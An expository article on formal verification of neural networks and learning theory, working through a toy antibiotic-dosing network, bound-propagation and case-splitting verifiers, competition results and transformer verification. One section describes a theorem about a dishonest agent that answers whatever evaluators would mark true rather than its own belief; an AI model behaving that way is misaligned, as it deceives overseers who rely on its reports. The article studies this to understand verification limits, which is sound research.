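# Formal theories of learning in neural networks and the verification of AI systems

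## Training, specifications and guarantees

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, and training is an automatic search for values that make the function fit a set of examples. Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data such searches need and how well their results hold up on new inputs. Formal verification comes from software and hardware engineering. A verifier takes a system and a precise statement of what it must or must not do, and tries to prove that the system complies. AI systems pose a difficulty that circuits mostly do not, because nobody chose the network's constants on purpose and no existing theory predicts in detail which ones training will find.

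### A network and its training

A network can be written as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ (theta) is the list of constants, called parameters or weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into an architecture (the form of f), a dataset, a numerical objective and a rule for updating θ. An example small enough to work out by hand can include all four.

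Suppose a network recommends doses of an antibiotic. Its input x is the concentration of the drug in the patient's blood, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 is the highest safe level. The network has a single neuron with two parameters, w and b:

f(x; w, b) = max(0, wx + b)

The training data are three decisions by clinicians: a dose of 1 at concentration 0, a dose of 0.5 at concentration 0.5, and no dose at concentration 1. The objective, or loss, is the average squared gap between the network's dose and the clinician's:

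L(w, b) = (1/3) Σ (f(xᵢ; w, b) − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient ∇L, which lists the slope of the loss in each parameter, and moves the parameters downhill by a multiple η of that slope, the learning rate:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Training starts with w = 0 and b = 0.5, so every patient gets a dose of 0.5 and the loss is 0.167. The slope of the loss is 1/3 in w and 0 in b. With η = 0.3, the first step therefore moves w to −0.1 and leaves b unchanged, and the loss falls to 0.138. Further steps move the parameters towards w = −1 and b = 1, where the network is f(x) = max(0, 1 − x) and fits all three examples exactly.

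The result of training also depends on the starting point. With w = 0 and b = −1, the neuron outputs 0 for every example, and so does every nearby setting. Both slopes are zero, so gradient descent never changes w or b, and the network never prescribes anything, even though the data and the update rule are the same as before.

Theorists usually assume that the training examples are independent draws from some probability distribution P, the training distribution. The error that matters in use is the error on draws the network has not trained on, which developers estimate by holding some examples back from training. If the clinician in a held-out example gave 0.8 at concentration 0.25 and the trained network outputs 0.75, the squared error is 0.0025. For networks that output labels, the usual measure is the error rate er(f), the probability that a fresh example from P gets the wrong label.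 Both measures apply only to P. If the hospital trained the network on adults and then uses it on a children's ward, the inputs come from another distribution (a distribution shift), and the held-out error on adults gives no guarantee about the error on children.

### Writing down what the network must do

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do, precise enough for someone to prove or refute. The most common kind for networks consists of an input set X and an output set Y, in the notation of *SpecRepair* (2021), and holds if every point of X produces an output in Y. X is typically a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. For the dosing network, one such property is that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x between 0 and 1. The proof for the trained weights takes one line: if x is at least 0, then 1 − x is at most 1. The bound can fail outside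 the box, where a faulty sensor reading of −0.5 produces a dose of 1.5.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on an annual contest for tools that prove properties of this kind. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in finite-precision arithmetic, so the two can disagree very close to a boundary. Earlier contests let a counterexample miss the specified constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the property being checked, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted a slightly looser one, and both would count as correct. The 2026 rules require the counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output misses the constraints by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample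 still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

"Never recommends a lethal dose" is harder to specify. A dose is a number and "never" is a quantifier, but "lethal" has no mathematical definition. The same dose may harm one patient and not another, so the network's output alone does not determine whether it is lethal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes input-output properties from input-outcome properties such as this one. Input-outcome properties require a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules from which to build one.

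In practice engineers put a cruder word in place of the difficult one. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, built a dosing controller for vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. They replaced the idea of an overdose with a ceiling, C_safe, on the concentration in the blood. They replaced the patient with a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single volume that clears the drug at a rate proportional to its concentration. In this model a dose D raises the concentration to a peak of κD, after which it falls, where

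κ = (kₐ/kₑ)^(−kₑ/(kₐ − kₑ)) / V

for absorption rate kₐ, elimination rate kₑ and volume V. With kₐ = 1 and kₑ = 0.1 per hour, for example, the peak comes about 2.6 hours after the dose and κ is about 0.77/V. The requirement on the network is then that for every concentration c up to C_safe,

c + κ f(c) ≤ C_safe

Every term is now defined, so we can see what the substitution lost. For the small network with C_safe = 1 and a patient with κ = 1, the left side is c + (1 − c) = 1, and the property just holds. For a smaller patient with κ = 1.2, the first dose raises the concentration from 0 to 1.2 and the property fails, although no weight has changed. The stuck network that never prescribes anything passes for every patient, because the property sets a ceiling on concentration but doesn't require the infection to be cured. Sirman and colleagues note that too little vancomycin risks treatment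 failure.

"Answers honestly" is even harder to specify, because it refers to something inside the network. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) uses a standard definition of lying, which is making a statement one believes to be false with the intention that the listener accept it. On this account, honesty depends on whether statements match beliefs, while accuracy depends on whether beliefs match the facts, so a misinformed system can still be honest. If a function B gave the answer the network believes for each question q, the specification would simply be f(q) = B(q) for every q. But although f is defined, researchers have not agreed on a definition of B. *Truthful AI* (2021) held that an account of AI honesty must first characterise AI beliefs, and left open whether systems of that time had beliefs at all.

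*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an agent's beliefs can be represented as a causal model, a graph of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and uses this model to define honesty exactly. The definition can be used to prove theorems, but checking a real network against it would still require finding the causal model in the network's weights.

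These problems also arise outside medicine and honesty. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls writing specifications one of the hardest and least discussed problems in the field. Its example is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input not change the output. Much of the literature measures the size of a change by the numerical distance between inputs, but slightly rotating a photograph can be a large change by that measure.

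### What a proof can be about

Once training stops, θ is a list of known numbers and f is an ordinary function. The proof that the dosing network's output stays at or below 1 used the values w = −1 and b = 1, but it did not depend on how training produced them. The proof no longer applies once the network is retrained.

A training procedure is also a function, which takes a dataset and a starting point and returns weights. A theorem about the procedure covers networks that do not exist yet, so it is more valuable than a theorem about a single trained network, and usually much harder to prove. Even for one neuron, the claim "gradient descent on these three examples produces a network that fits them" is false without a condition on the starting point.

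The main result of Friedl and colleagues is a negative theorem of this kind. They imagine an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, which appear in the reports, but they have no record of whether the sun was shining, so the reward cannot depend directly on the sunshine. One possible agent honestly reports its own best estimate, while another gives whichever answer it works out the evaluators would mark as true. Both can earn full reward as long as the evaluators make no mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent.

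The theorem rules out certainty but does not show that dishonest agents are likely, because it assigns no probability to either outcome. It concerns idealised agents that act optimally under every possible shift in their environment, and it does not cover strategies that examine the agent's internals.

Proofs can also cover the whole system around the network. Sirman and colleagues wanted to show that the patient's concentration never exceeds the ceiling C_safe, however many doses follow. The interval between doses is at least as long as the time to peak, so the contribution of earlier doses is already falling when a new one arrives. From then on, the total is at most the current concentration plus the new peak, and the network property caps that sum at C_safe. The same reasoning applies to every later dose. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem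 Prover of Your Choice* (2026) states that, for any neural network with this property, an overdose cannot occur in the model. The system proof therefore depends on the network's weights only through one inequality, which a separate tool can check.

The system proof has a wider scope, but it depends on assumptions about the body. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin use several compartments. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to adjust confidence in a proof for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in the real world. For ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%.

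### Four forms of guarantee

Guarantees also differ in their quantifiers, and much confusion about "provably safe" systems probably comes from conflating them. Dalrymple and colleagues use one name for several forms of guarantee, ranging from a proof for all inputs, to a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, to an estimate that converges as computation grows.

Under a worst-case guarantee, f(x; θ) lies in Y for every x in X. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside X or show that Y captures what anyone wanted.

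**With probability 1 − δ over the training sample.** Write S for a random sample of n examples and f_S for the function that training returns. The guarantee has the form

Pr_S( er(f_S) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

A rough example shows where such numbers come from. Suppose training picks one of 1,000 candidate functions and always returns one that fits all of its 1,000 examples. A candidate with an error rate of 1% or more fits them all with probability at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.00004. Summed over the candidates, the chance that any such candidate fits every example is below 0.044, so with probability above 95% the returned function errs on fewer than 1% of new inputs. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) uses the same argument for finite classes. The argument doesn't show which inputs the function gets wrong, or whether this sample was one of the rare ones for which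 the bound fails. Over a million recommendations, an error rate just under 1% still allows nearly 10,000 mistakes.

**On average over inputs.** For a fixed network and a loss ℓ on single examples,

E_P( ℓ(f(x; θ), y) ) ≤ ε

or, in more ambitious theories, the average equals a predicted value. The gap here is in the rare cases. An average overdose of 0.001 units could mean that every patient gets 0.001 too much. It could equally mean that one patient in a thousand gets a whole unit too much. The lines of research that Simon and colleagues review mostly aim at accurate predictions of this average-case kind, and put less weight on rigorous worst-case bounds.

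**In the limit.** With unlimited data, the claim is that

E( er(f_S) ) → 0 as n → ∞

This leaves open how fast the error falls, which can be arbitrarily slowly. Bousquet and colleagues recall that, under mild conditions, some learning algorithm reaches zero error in the limit on every distribution its class of functions can fit, even when the class contains every measurable function. But in that case, for any rate that shrinks to zero, there is a distribution on which the error is at or above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. For example, the rate 1/log₁₀ n does not fall below 1% until the sample size n passes 10¹⁰⁰. Even when the error falls exponentially, as C·e^(−cn), the constants C and c may depend on the unknown distribution, so the theorem does not give a numerical error bound for a given dataset.

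Infinite-width limits, where the number of neurons per layer grows without bound, have a similar gap, since every real network is finite. They also have a gap of their own because, according to Simon and colleagues, there are two such limits with qualitatively different behaviour, depending on how quickly the initial weights shrink as the network widens. The network's internal representations barely change during training in one limit and adapt to the data in the other.

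### The questions learning theory has asked

The earliest theoretical work, on the model neurons of the mid-twentieth century, concerned what a network can represent. The dosing neuron can represent a dose that falls steadily as concentration rises, but no choice of w and b will make it represent one that rises and then falls. According to Simon and colleagues, attention then moved to the statistical question of when a finite sample is enough. The classic answer is the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, from Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and Valiant in 1984. It gives the best worst-case error rate that a learner can guarantee across all data distributions. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) repeats the common criticism that such a guarantee does not capture the possibly faster learning on any one distribution. This matters because a developer normally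 has only one. Alongside PAC theory, physicists worked out the average behaviour of simple models.

Simple gradient methods fit deep networks to their data even though the loss is not convex (it can have many separate valleys), and the networks do better on new inputs than the classical guarantees can explain. The question therefore became what training produces. A theory of learning useful for verification would derive properties of the trained function from the architecture, data, loss and update rule, before training is run. For the dosing neuron this is a short calculation, because three examples determine two parameters and the only complication is the starting point where training gets stuck. A large network often has more parameters than training examples. Many settings of θ then fit the data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs, and the theory would have to determine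 which of them gradient descent returns.

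## What can be proved about a trained network without a theory of learning

The proof about the dosing neuron used only its weights, an input set X and an output set Y. Tools for networks with millions of weights use the same three things and treat the network as a long arithmetic formula.

*When to Trust AI*, by Kwiatkowska and Zhang, calls a verification algorithm sound if every property it reports as true holds for the network. The algorithm is complete if it never answers "unknown" and reports a property as false only when the network violates it. Many of the fastest methods are sound but incomplete.

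A network with two neurons is enough to show how the main methods differ:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z) that the dosing neuron used. The input set is the interval from 0 to 1, and the specification is f(x) ≤ 0.6. A graph shows that the property holds, since f rises from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. A verifier has to prove such properties for networks whose functions nobody can graph. Running the network on a thousand inputs would not prove the property, because a violation could lie between two of them.

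### Interval bounds

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for every neuron through the network, layer by layer. For a weighted sum, the upper limit combines the upper limits of the inputs with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the old limits gives the new ones. In the example:

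- x lies in [0, 1], so ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1].
- x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies in [0, 0.5].
- f is at least 0 − 0.5 and at most 1 − 0, so it lies in [−0.5, 1].

This interval contains the true range, [0, 0.5]. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general principle of abstract interpretation, in which each operation is replaced by a simpler one whose result always contains every true output. The limits are sound, but the proof fails because the upper limit of 1 is above 0.6. An output of 1 is impossible because the first neuron would have to output 1, which happens only at x = 1, while the second output 0, which happens only when x is at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic includes this combination because it does not track that both neurons depend on the same x.

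Cutting the input set into pieces lowers the upper limit, but slowly. On [0, 0.5] the limit is 0.5, which is low enough. On [0.5, 1] it is still 1, because the method gives 0.5 + w on any piece of width w in that half. Cutting that half into five pieces of width 0.1 is enough, so we can prove the property with six pieces in total. But if a network has d inputs and we cut the range of each into ten, there are 10^d pieces. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, which would mean 10^3072 pieces.

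### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation keeps some of the information that intervals throw away. Instead of two numbers, it bounds each neuron between two straight-line functions of the input. Suppose the value h entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0, so in both cases a straight line describes it exactly. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above it, needs an approximation. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give one that is equivalent to

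αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope that the tool can choose.

On [0, 1] the first neuron of the example is stable, so ReLU(x) = x. The second is unstable, with l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, and its output is at least α(x − 0.5). Therefore

f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

The right side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5α. With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound. Any α of 0.8 or more proves the specification, and α = 1 gives 0.5, the true maximum. Some tools choose the slopes automatically. One of them, α,β-CROWN, won the 2026 verification contest. It adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, the uphill version of the gradient descent used to train networks.

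If the input set grows to [−1, 1], no choice of slope works, although the true maximum is still 0.5. The first neuron is now unstable too, and its upper line is 0.5 + 0.5x. The bound on f becomes 0.5 + 0.5x − α(x − 0.5), which equals 1 − 0.5α at x = 1 and 1.5α at x = −1. The larger of these two values is smallest at α = 0.5, where both are 0.75, so the method returns "unknown" for a property that is true.

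### Splitting into cases

Complete methods use the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, which is easy to check on a box.

A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic, searches for a counterexample, meaning an x in [0, 1] with f(x) > 0.6. Two neurons have four on/off patterns, but x is never negative, so the first neuron can count as always on, which leaves two cases. If x is at most 0.5, then f(x) = x, so a counterexample would need x to be above 0.6, which is impossible in this case. If x is at least 0.5, then f(x) = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is not above 0.6. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds.

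Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice as arithmetic. Write a for the output of the second neuron, and z for a switch that must be 0 or 1. The constraints are

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x − 0.5, a ≤ 0.5z, a ≤ x − 0.5z

With z = 1 the constraints force a = x − 0.5, and with z = 0 they force a = 0. A solver that maximises x − a then returns 0.5. If the solver lets z take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints allow every a up to 0.5x, which is the upper line from the linear relaxation. Integer solvers typically start from this looser problem and fix the switches only as needed.

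Branch and bound combines the two ideas. It starts with bounds that are quick to compute and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise, it splits one unstable neuron into its on and off cases and repeats the process on each. For the input set [−1, 1], one split at x = 0 is enough. On the negative side both neurons output 0, and the positive side is the problem already solved with linear bounds. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 contest all use branch and bound and compute the bounds on graphics processors.

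### What the hardness results imply

A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. More precisely, the question is whether some input in X breaks the property. Running the network on such an input quickly confirms that it does, so the question is in NP. It is NP-complete because every problem in NP can be translated into a question of this form.

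One of the contest's benchmarks is a set of such translations. Each of its 100 networks encodes a formula in true/false variables, and the question is whether any assignment makes the formula true. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half gives a positive output whenever any input is neither 0 nor 1. A verifier solves the formula by determining whether the first half's output can reach 1 while the second half's output stays at 0 or below.

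Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can answer all such questions in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. This result applies to an infinite family of networks and does not imply that any particular network is hard. The benchmark's formulas have up to 100 variables, and so up to about 10³⁰ assignments, yet four tools solved all 100 networks.

The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues studied are another example. They were prototypes for ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 ReLUs, so the worst case is about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Their algorithm, Reluplex, lets the ReLU constraints fail temporarily while it searches, repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron only when repair does not work. Many neurons never needed to be split. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some did not finish.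 In 2026, three tools solved all 186 verification problems about these networks, with a limit of just under two minutes per problem.

These results do not make the next network easy to verify. Training might produce networks with short proofs or networks without them, and the NP-completeness theorem does not show which. Some researchers hope to shorten proofs by using knowledge of a network's internal structure.

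Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Neither theorem applies to a fixed ReLU network, because the network performs the same finite number of operations on every input, and a verifier can always finish by solving at most 2ⁿ linear problems. The theorems also rule out only an algorithm that works for every program. Many individual programs are still easy to verify, such as one that prints 0 and stops.

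One complication is that many modern networks use the exponential function, and nobody has found an unconditional procedure that decides all statements about exact real numbers involving it. But on an actual computer the inputs have finite precision, so there are finitely many to check. The other complication is that a network can be part of a larger program. A language model that runs in a loop with unlimited external memory could in principle simulate any program, so the undecidability theorems apply to the class of such systems. A cap on memory and running time makes the question decidable again, but hardly practical to decide. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

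### What the tools can handle

The yearly contest provides the best public evidence of what works. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 contest ranked 13 tools on 24 benchmarks, which contained 467 networks and 3,373 verification problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

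The most common property is local robustness. In Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition, a classifier f with one score fᵢ per class is locally robust at an input x with correct label y if

for every x′ within distance ε of x, the highest score is f_y(x′)

For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single colour value. Since these values run from 0 to 255, ε = 2/255 lets each one change by up to two steps. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on six of the benchmarks.

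| Networks | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | same class across a box of sentence encodings | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | limits on the advice given | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
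| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | local robustness | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | local robustness | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The headline rate of 94% falls to 91% without the sentence classifiers, which are tiny but account for almost a third of the questions. A question also counts as solved when a tool finds a counterexample to the claimed property, which happened for 61% of the sentence classifiers' properties. The contest's questions are not a random sample, because their proposers choose them and often filter out those that are too easy.

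Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is the largest network whose size Ladner and colleagues list, and its 18 questions include some in which only one pixel may change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but the winner failed to answer more than a third of the questions about them. The number of unstable neurons usually matters more, and depends on both the network and the size of the input set.

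Splitting into cases accounts for much of the progress. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify. A benchmark proposed in 2026 uses image classifiers trained this way. The paper proposing it reports certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool can prove robustness. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one network reached 84% ordinary accuracy and 66% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255. At ε = 8/255, the same architecture reached 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so training for verifiability greatly reduces accuracy. Even for these networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle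 5% of 60,000 questions within 1,000 seconds each.

A proof also depends on the tool being free of bugs. The 2026 contest counted 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples against NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark that contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, which the coding agent Claude Code wrote over two months under the direction of two researchers, had none and came second. Ladner and colleagues set a longer-term goal of having tools output proofs that others can check.

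### Transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks. Their central operation, attention, takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input. The weights come from products of two quantities that both depend on the input, followed by the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. Suppose there are two weights, each known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and both positions hold the value 10. The true average is always 10, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 8 to 12 because it ignores the fact that one weight falls when the other rises. One remedy, in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026), is to write all the weights in terms of the same symbols, so that later steps don't treat them as independent.

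The contest's vision transformers have two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. Their proposers simplified them to make verification feasible, replacing the usual normalisation step with an easier one. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 questions about them, while the winner proved 123. There is some reason to doubt ACT's result, since it had ten incorrect answers or missing counterexamples in other parts of the track. The proposers had also removed questions with known counterexamples, so a false proof here would probably go undetected.

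Work on language models is at an even earlier stage. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) starts from a model the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. It replaces one mechanism that handles quotation marks with a short symbolic program, then adjusts the rest of the model so that no other route bypasses the program. The proofs cover equivalence to the program and robustness on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The paper states that this does not verify the unmodified GPT-2.

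*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) carries bounds through whole transformer blocks. Some steps stay exact, but softmax and normalisation add approximation error. The paper compares two attention heads in BERT-tiny, a very small language model. With a ball of radius 0.002 around the inputs, the bounds for both heads were too loose to tell them apart. Input sets shaped around paraphrases of a sentence did separate them, so for language the shape of the input set can matter as much as its size.

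Current AI systems are far larger than these networks. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish parameter counts, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2 had about a trillion in 2025. A trillion is roughly 7,000 times the size of VGG16 and 13 million times that of the contest's larger vision transformer. Memory is one obstacle, because standard tools must fit the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes this limit and adapts techniques from large-scale training to spread the load over several processors. More processors will not help, though, if the bounds become too loose to prove anything, and looseness tends to build up with each layer.

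### What the proved properties express

Nearly all verified properties are either local robustness or limits on a controller, mainly because people know how to write these down. A control system's inputs are physical quantities, and engineers already state requirements in those terms. One ACAS Xu property is that the network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Another benchmark tests whether a small drone controller keeps reducing a measure of distance from stable flight. Local robustness is even easier to specify, since any labelled example and any ε give a specification automatically.

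"Classifies cats correctly" is a different kind of statement. It means that f(x) = "cat" exactly when x is in C, the set of all images that show a cat. But nobody has a formula for C. Such a formula would already classify cats perfectly, so there would be no need to train a network.

Robustness around labelled photographs covers only a tiny part of C. A proof at ε = 2/255 applies to one photograph and to copies that are nearly indistinguishable from it. The proof usually doesn't cover a copy shifted by a single pixel, and it doesn't cover photographs of other cats. A network that outputs "cat" for every input is robust at every picture of a cat, for any ε. The property can also be too strict. If ε is large enough to include an image that really shows a dog, a correct classifier violates the specification.

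A trivial network that labels every photograph "cat" scores poorly on certified accuracy, because the test set also contains dogs. But a certified accuracy of 66% applies only to the 10,000 photographs in the test set. Any claim about new photographs requires a statistical argument, of the kind that generalisation bounds provide.

Some benchmarks try to get closer to what people mean by using another network to define the input set. In one of them, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The benchmark takes its network from earlier research, which joined an image generator to the front of the controller, so the combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. These proofs improve on those about small changes to one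 picture because they cover a range of scenes, but they cover only images that the generator can produce. They don't show whether the generator, itself a trained network, has learned to produce images that match what a real camera would record.

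## Does verification need a theory of learning?

The taxiway proofs depend on how well a second network, the image generator, learned its task. Cases like this suggest that verification can't avoid questions about training for long. The full argument for that view has four steps:

1. The specifications that matter most use concepts, such as harm or honesty, that nobody has defined over raw inputs like pixels or text.
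2. A search for a proof over billions of weights fails unless it can use structure inside the network.
3. Training puts that structure there.
4. So a proof requires an account of what training produces.

### How well the premises hold

Harm is a concept that is hard to define. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a very detailed world model, as did the rule against lethal doses. A rule against advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful has the same problem as a rule about honesty. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss both rules, but they also list useful specifications that avoid such concepts, including that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials and that an AI chip stops working after a set time.

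Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a hard concept by specifying the whole system instead, an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues credit to Sanjit Seshia and his co-workers. For example, a car's camera network has to recognise pedestrians, and nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. But the car as a whole must never hit anything, and that requirement can be stated in terms of distances. Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before braking and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking, so the network must report every obstacle before the gap shrinks to 35 metres. This specification doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian, although relating metres to pixels still takes a model of the road and the camera. The premise therefore seems right for general-purpose assistants and wrong for many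 narrower systems.

The claim about proof search is an extrapolation, since the NP-completeness theorem does not show that large trained networks lack short proofs. Structure can make verification easier. A network with 100 ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, about 10³⁰. If it consists of ten modules of ten ReLUs each, and proving a simple condition on each module is enough to prove the property, a verifier needs to check only 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 patterns. The modules in a trained network are not labelled, so someone has to find them.

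Most of that structure does come from training, since the weights usually start random. The architecture supplies some of it too, such as the piecewise linearity that solvers exploit, and developers can add more by training for verifiability. Even if training created all of it, researchers might be able to find it by examining the trained weights. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, poses the open problem of when the trained weights are enough to interpret a model's behaviour and when researchers also need to know how the model learned.

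### The compiler objection

The step from "training creates the structure" to "a proof requires an account of training" is the weakest, as compilers show. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and engineers can verify the translation in two ways. They can prove the compiler correct for every program, or they can check each translation against its source without looking inside the compiler. Suppose the source computes 2x + 2y, and the compiler produces instructions that add x to y and double the result. The check needs only the identity 2x + 2y = 2(x + y). If a bug made the compiler double only y, the check would fail at x = 1 and y = 0.

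The same holds for networks. A proof about finished weights does not depend on how training produced them, and it would be just as valid if a hostile developer had chosen them by hand. It would also be stronger than most guarantees from a theory of learning, which usually give probabilities over training samples. A developer who needs certainty about one network would have to check that network anyway. Accordingly, the Guaranteed Safe AI framework that Dalrymple and colleagues propose allows any method of producing the AI, which can even remain uninterpretable. The objection is logically correct, and the four-step argument fails as stated.

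The objection leaves out the work that comes before the check. A compiler's checker compares two programs with exact meanings, but a trained network has no source program. The nearest equivalent is its training data, and infinitely many dosing functions agree with the three clinicians' decisions, so someone has to state the property separately. If the property is honesty, that may mean working out what the network represents internally.

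Someone also has to find the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that something is a needle. A few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof, but they don't help find one. A compiler can make the proof easier to find by recording which variable it put in which register. Gradient descent leaves no such record, only the weights and any earlier versions the developers saved.

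A theory of learning could help a prover choose which lemmas to try. If the theory predicted that training on arithmetic creates an internal quantity equal to the running total, for example, the prover could try that as a lemma. The theory wouldn't have to be right, because a false lemma would fail the check and only waste time. So a theory that guides the search can be much rougher than one that serves as a step in the proof. Interpretability research on trained weights could also guide the search, or an AI prover could try enormous numbers of lemmas instead. The argument therefore supports only the weaker claim that proofs about large networks and abstract properties probably require some guide to the network's structure, and a theory of learning is one candidate.

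### Systems that keep learning

Unlike a compiled program, which stays as it was when engineers checked it, some AI systems keep updating their weights in use. A proof about the current weights then no longer applies after the next update. One principle that Dalrymple and colleagues take from Seshia and his co-workers is that proofs made at design time should connect with checks made while the system runs.

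The dosing neuron can illustrate such a check. With w = −1 and b = 1, it meets the requirement c + f(c) ≤ 1 for a patient with κ = 1. Suppose the neuron keeps learning, and a clinician mistakenly enters a dose of 1.5 at concentration 0. The slope of the squared error with respect to b is 2(1 − 1.5) = −1, so one step at a learning rate of 0.3 raises b to 1.3. The next patient with no drug in the blood gets a dose of 1.3, which is above the ceiling.

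A guard can prevent this. The expression c + max(0, wc + b) is convex in c, so it is largest at one end of the range from 0 to 1. The requirement therefore holds exactly when

b ≤ 1 and w + b ≤ 0

If the system rejects every update that breaks either inequality, no future example can push a dose over the ceiling, whatever the learning rule does, so this guard needs no theory of learning. But the guard also accepts the stuck neuron that never treats anyone, so we would need a separate argument to show that the guarded system learns anything useful.

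Nobody can write the safe settings of a billion weights as two inequalities. The obvious alternative is to verify the network again after each update, but this works only if verification is at least as fast as learning. For systems that update often, a theorem about the update rule would be much more useful.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its learned parts

Guaranteed Safe AI moves much of the difficulty outside the network. It combines a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that certifies that the system meets the specification within the world model. In the vancomycin controller, these are the one-compartment model of the body, the ceiling on drug concentration, and the tools used to prove that the concentration stays below that ceiling.

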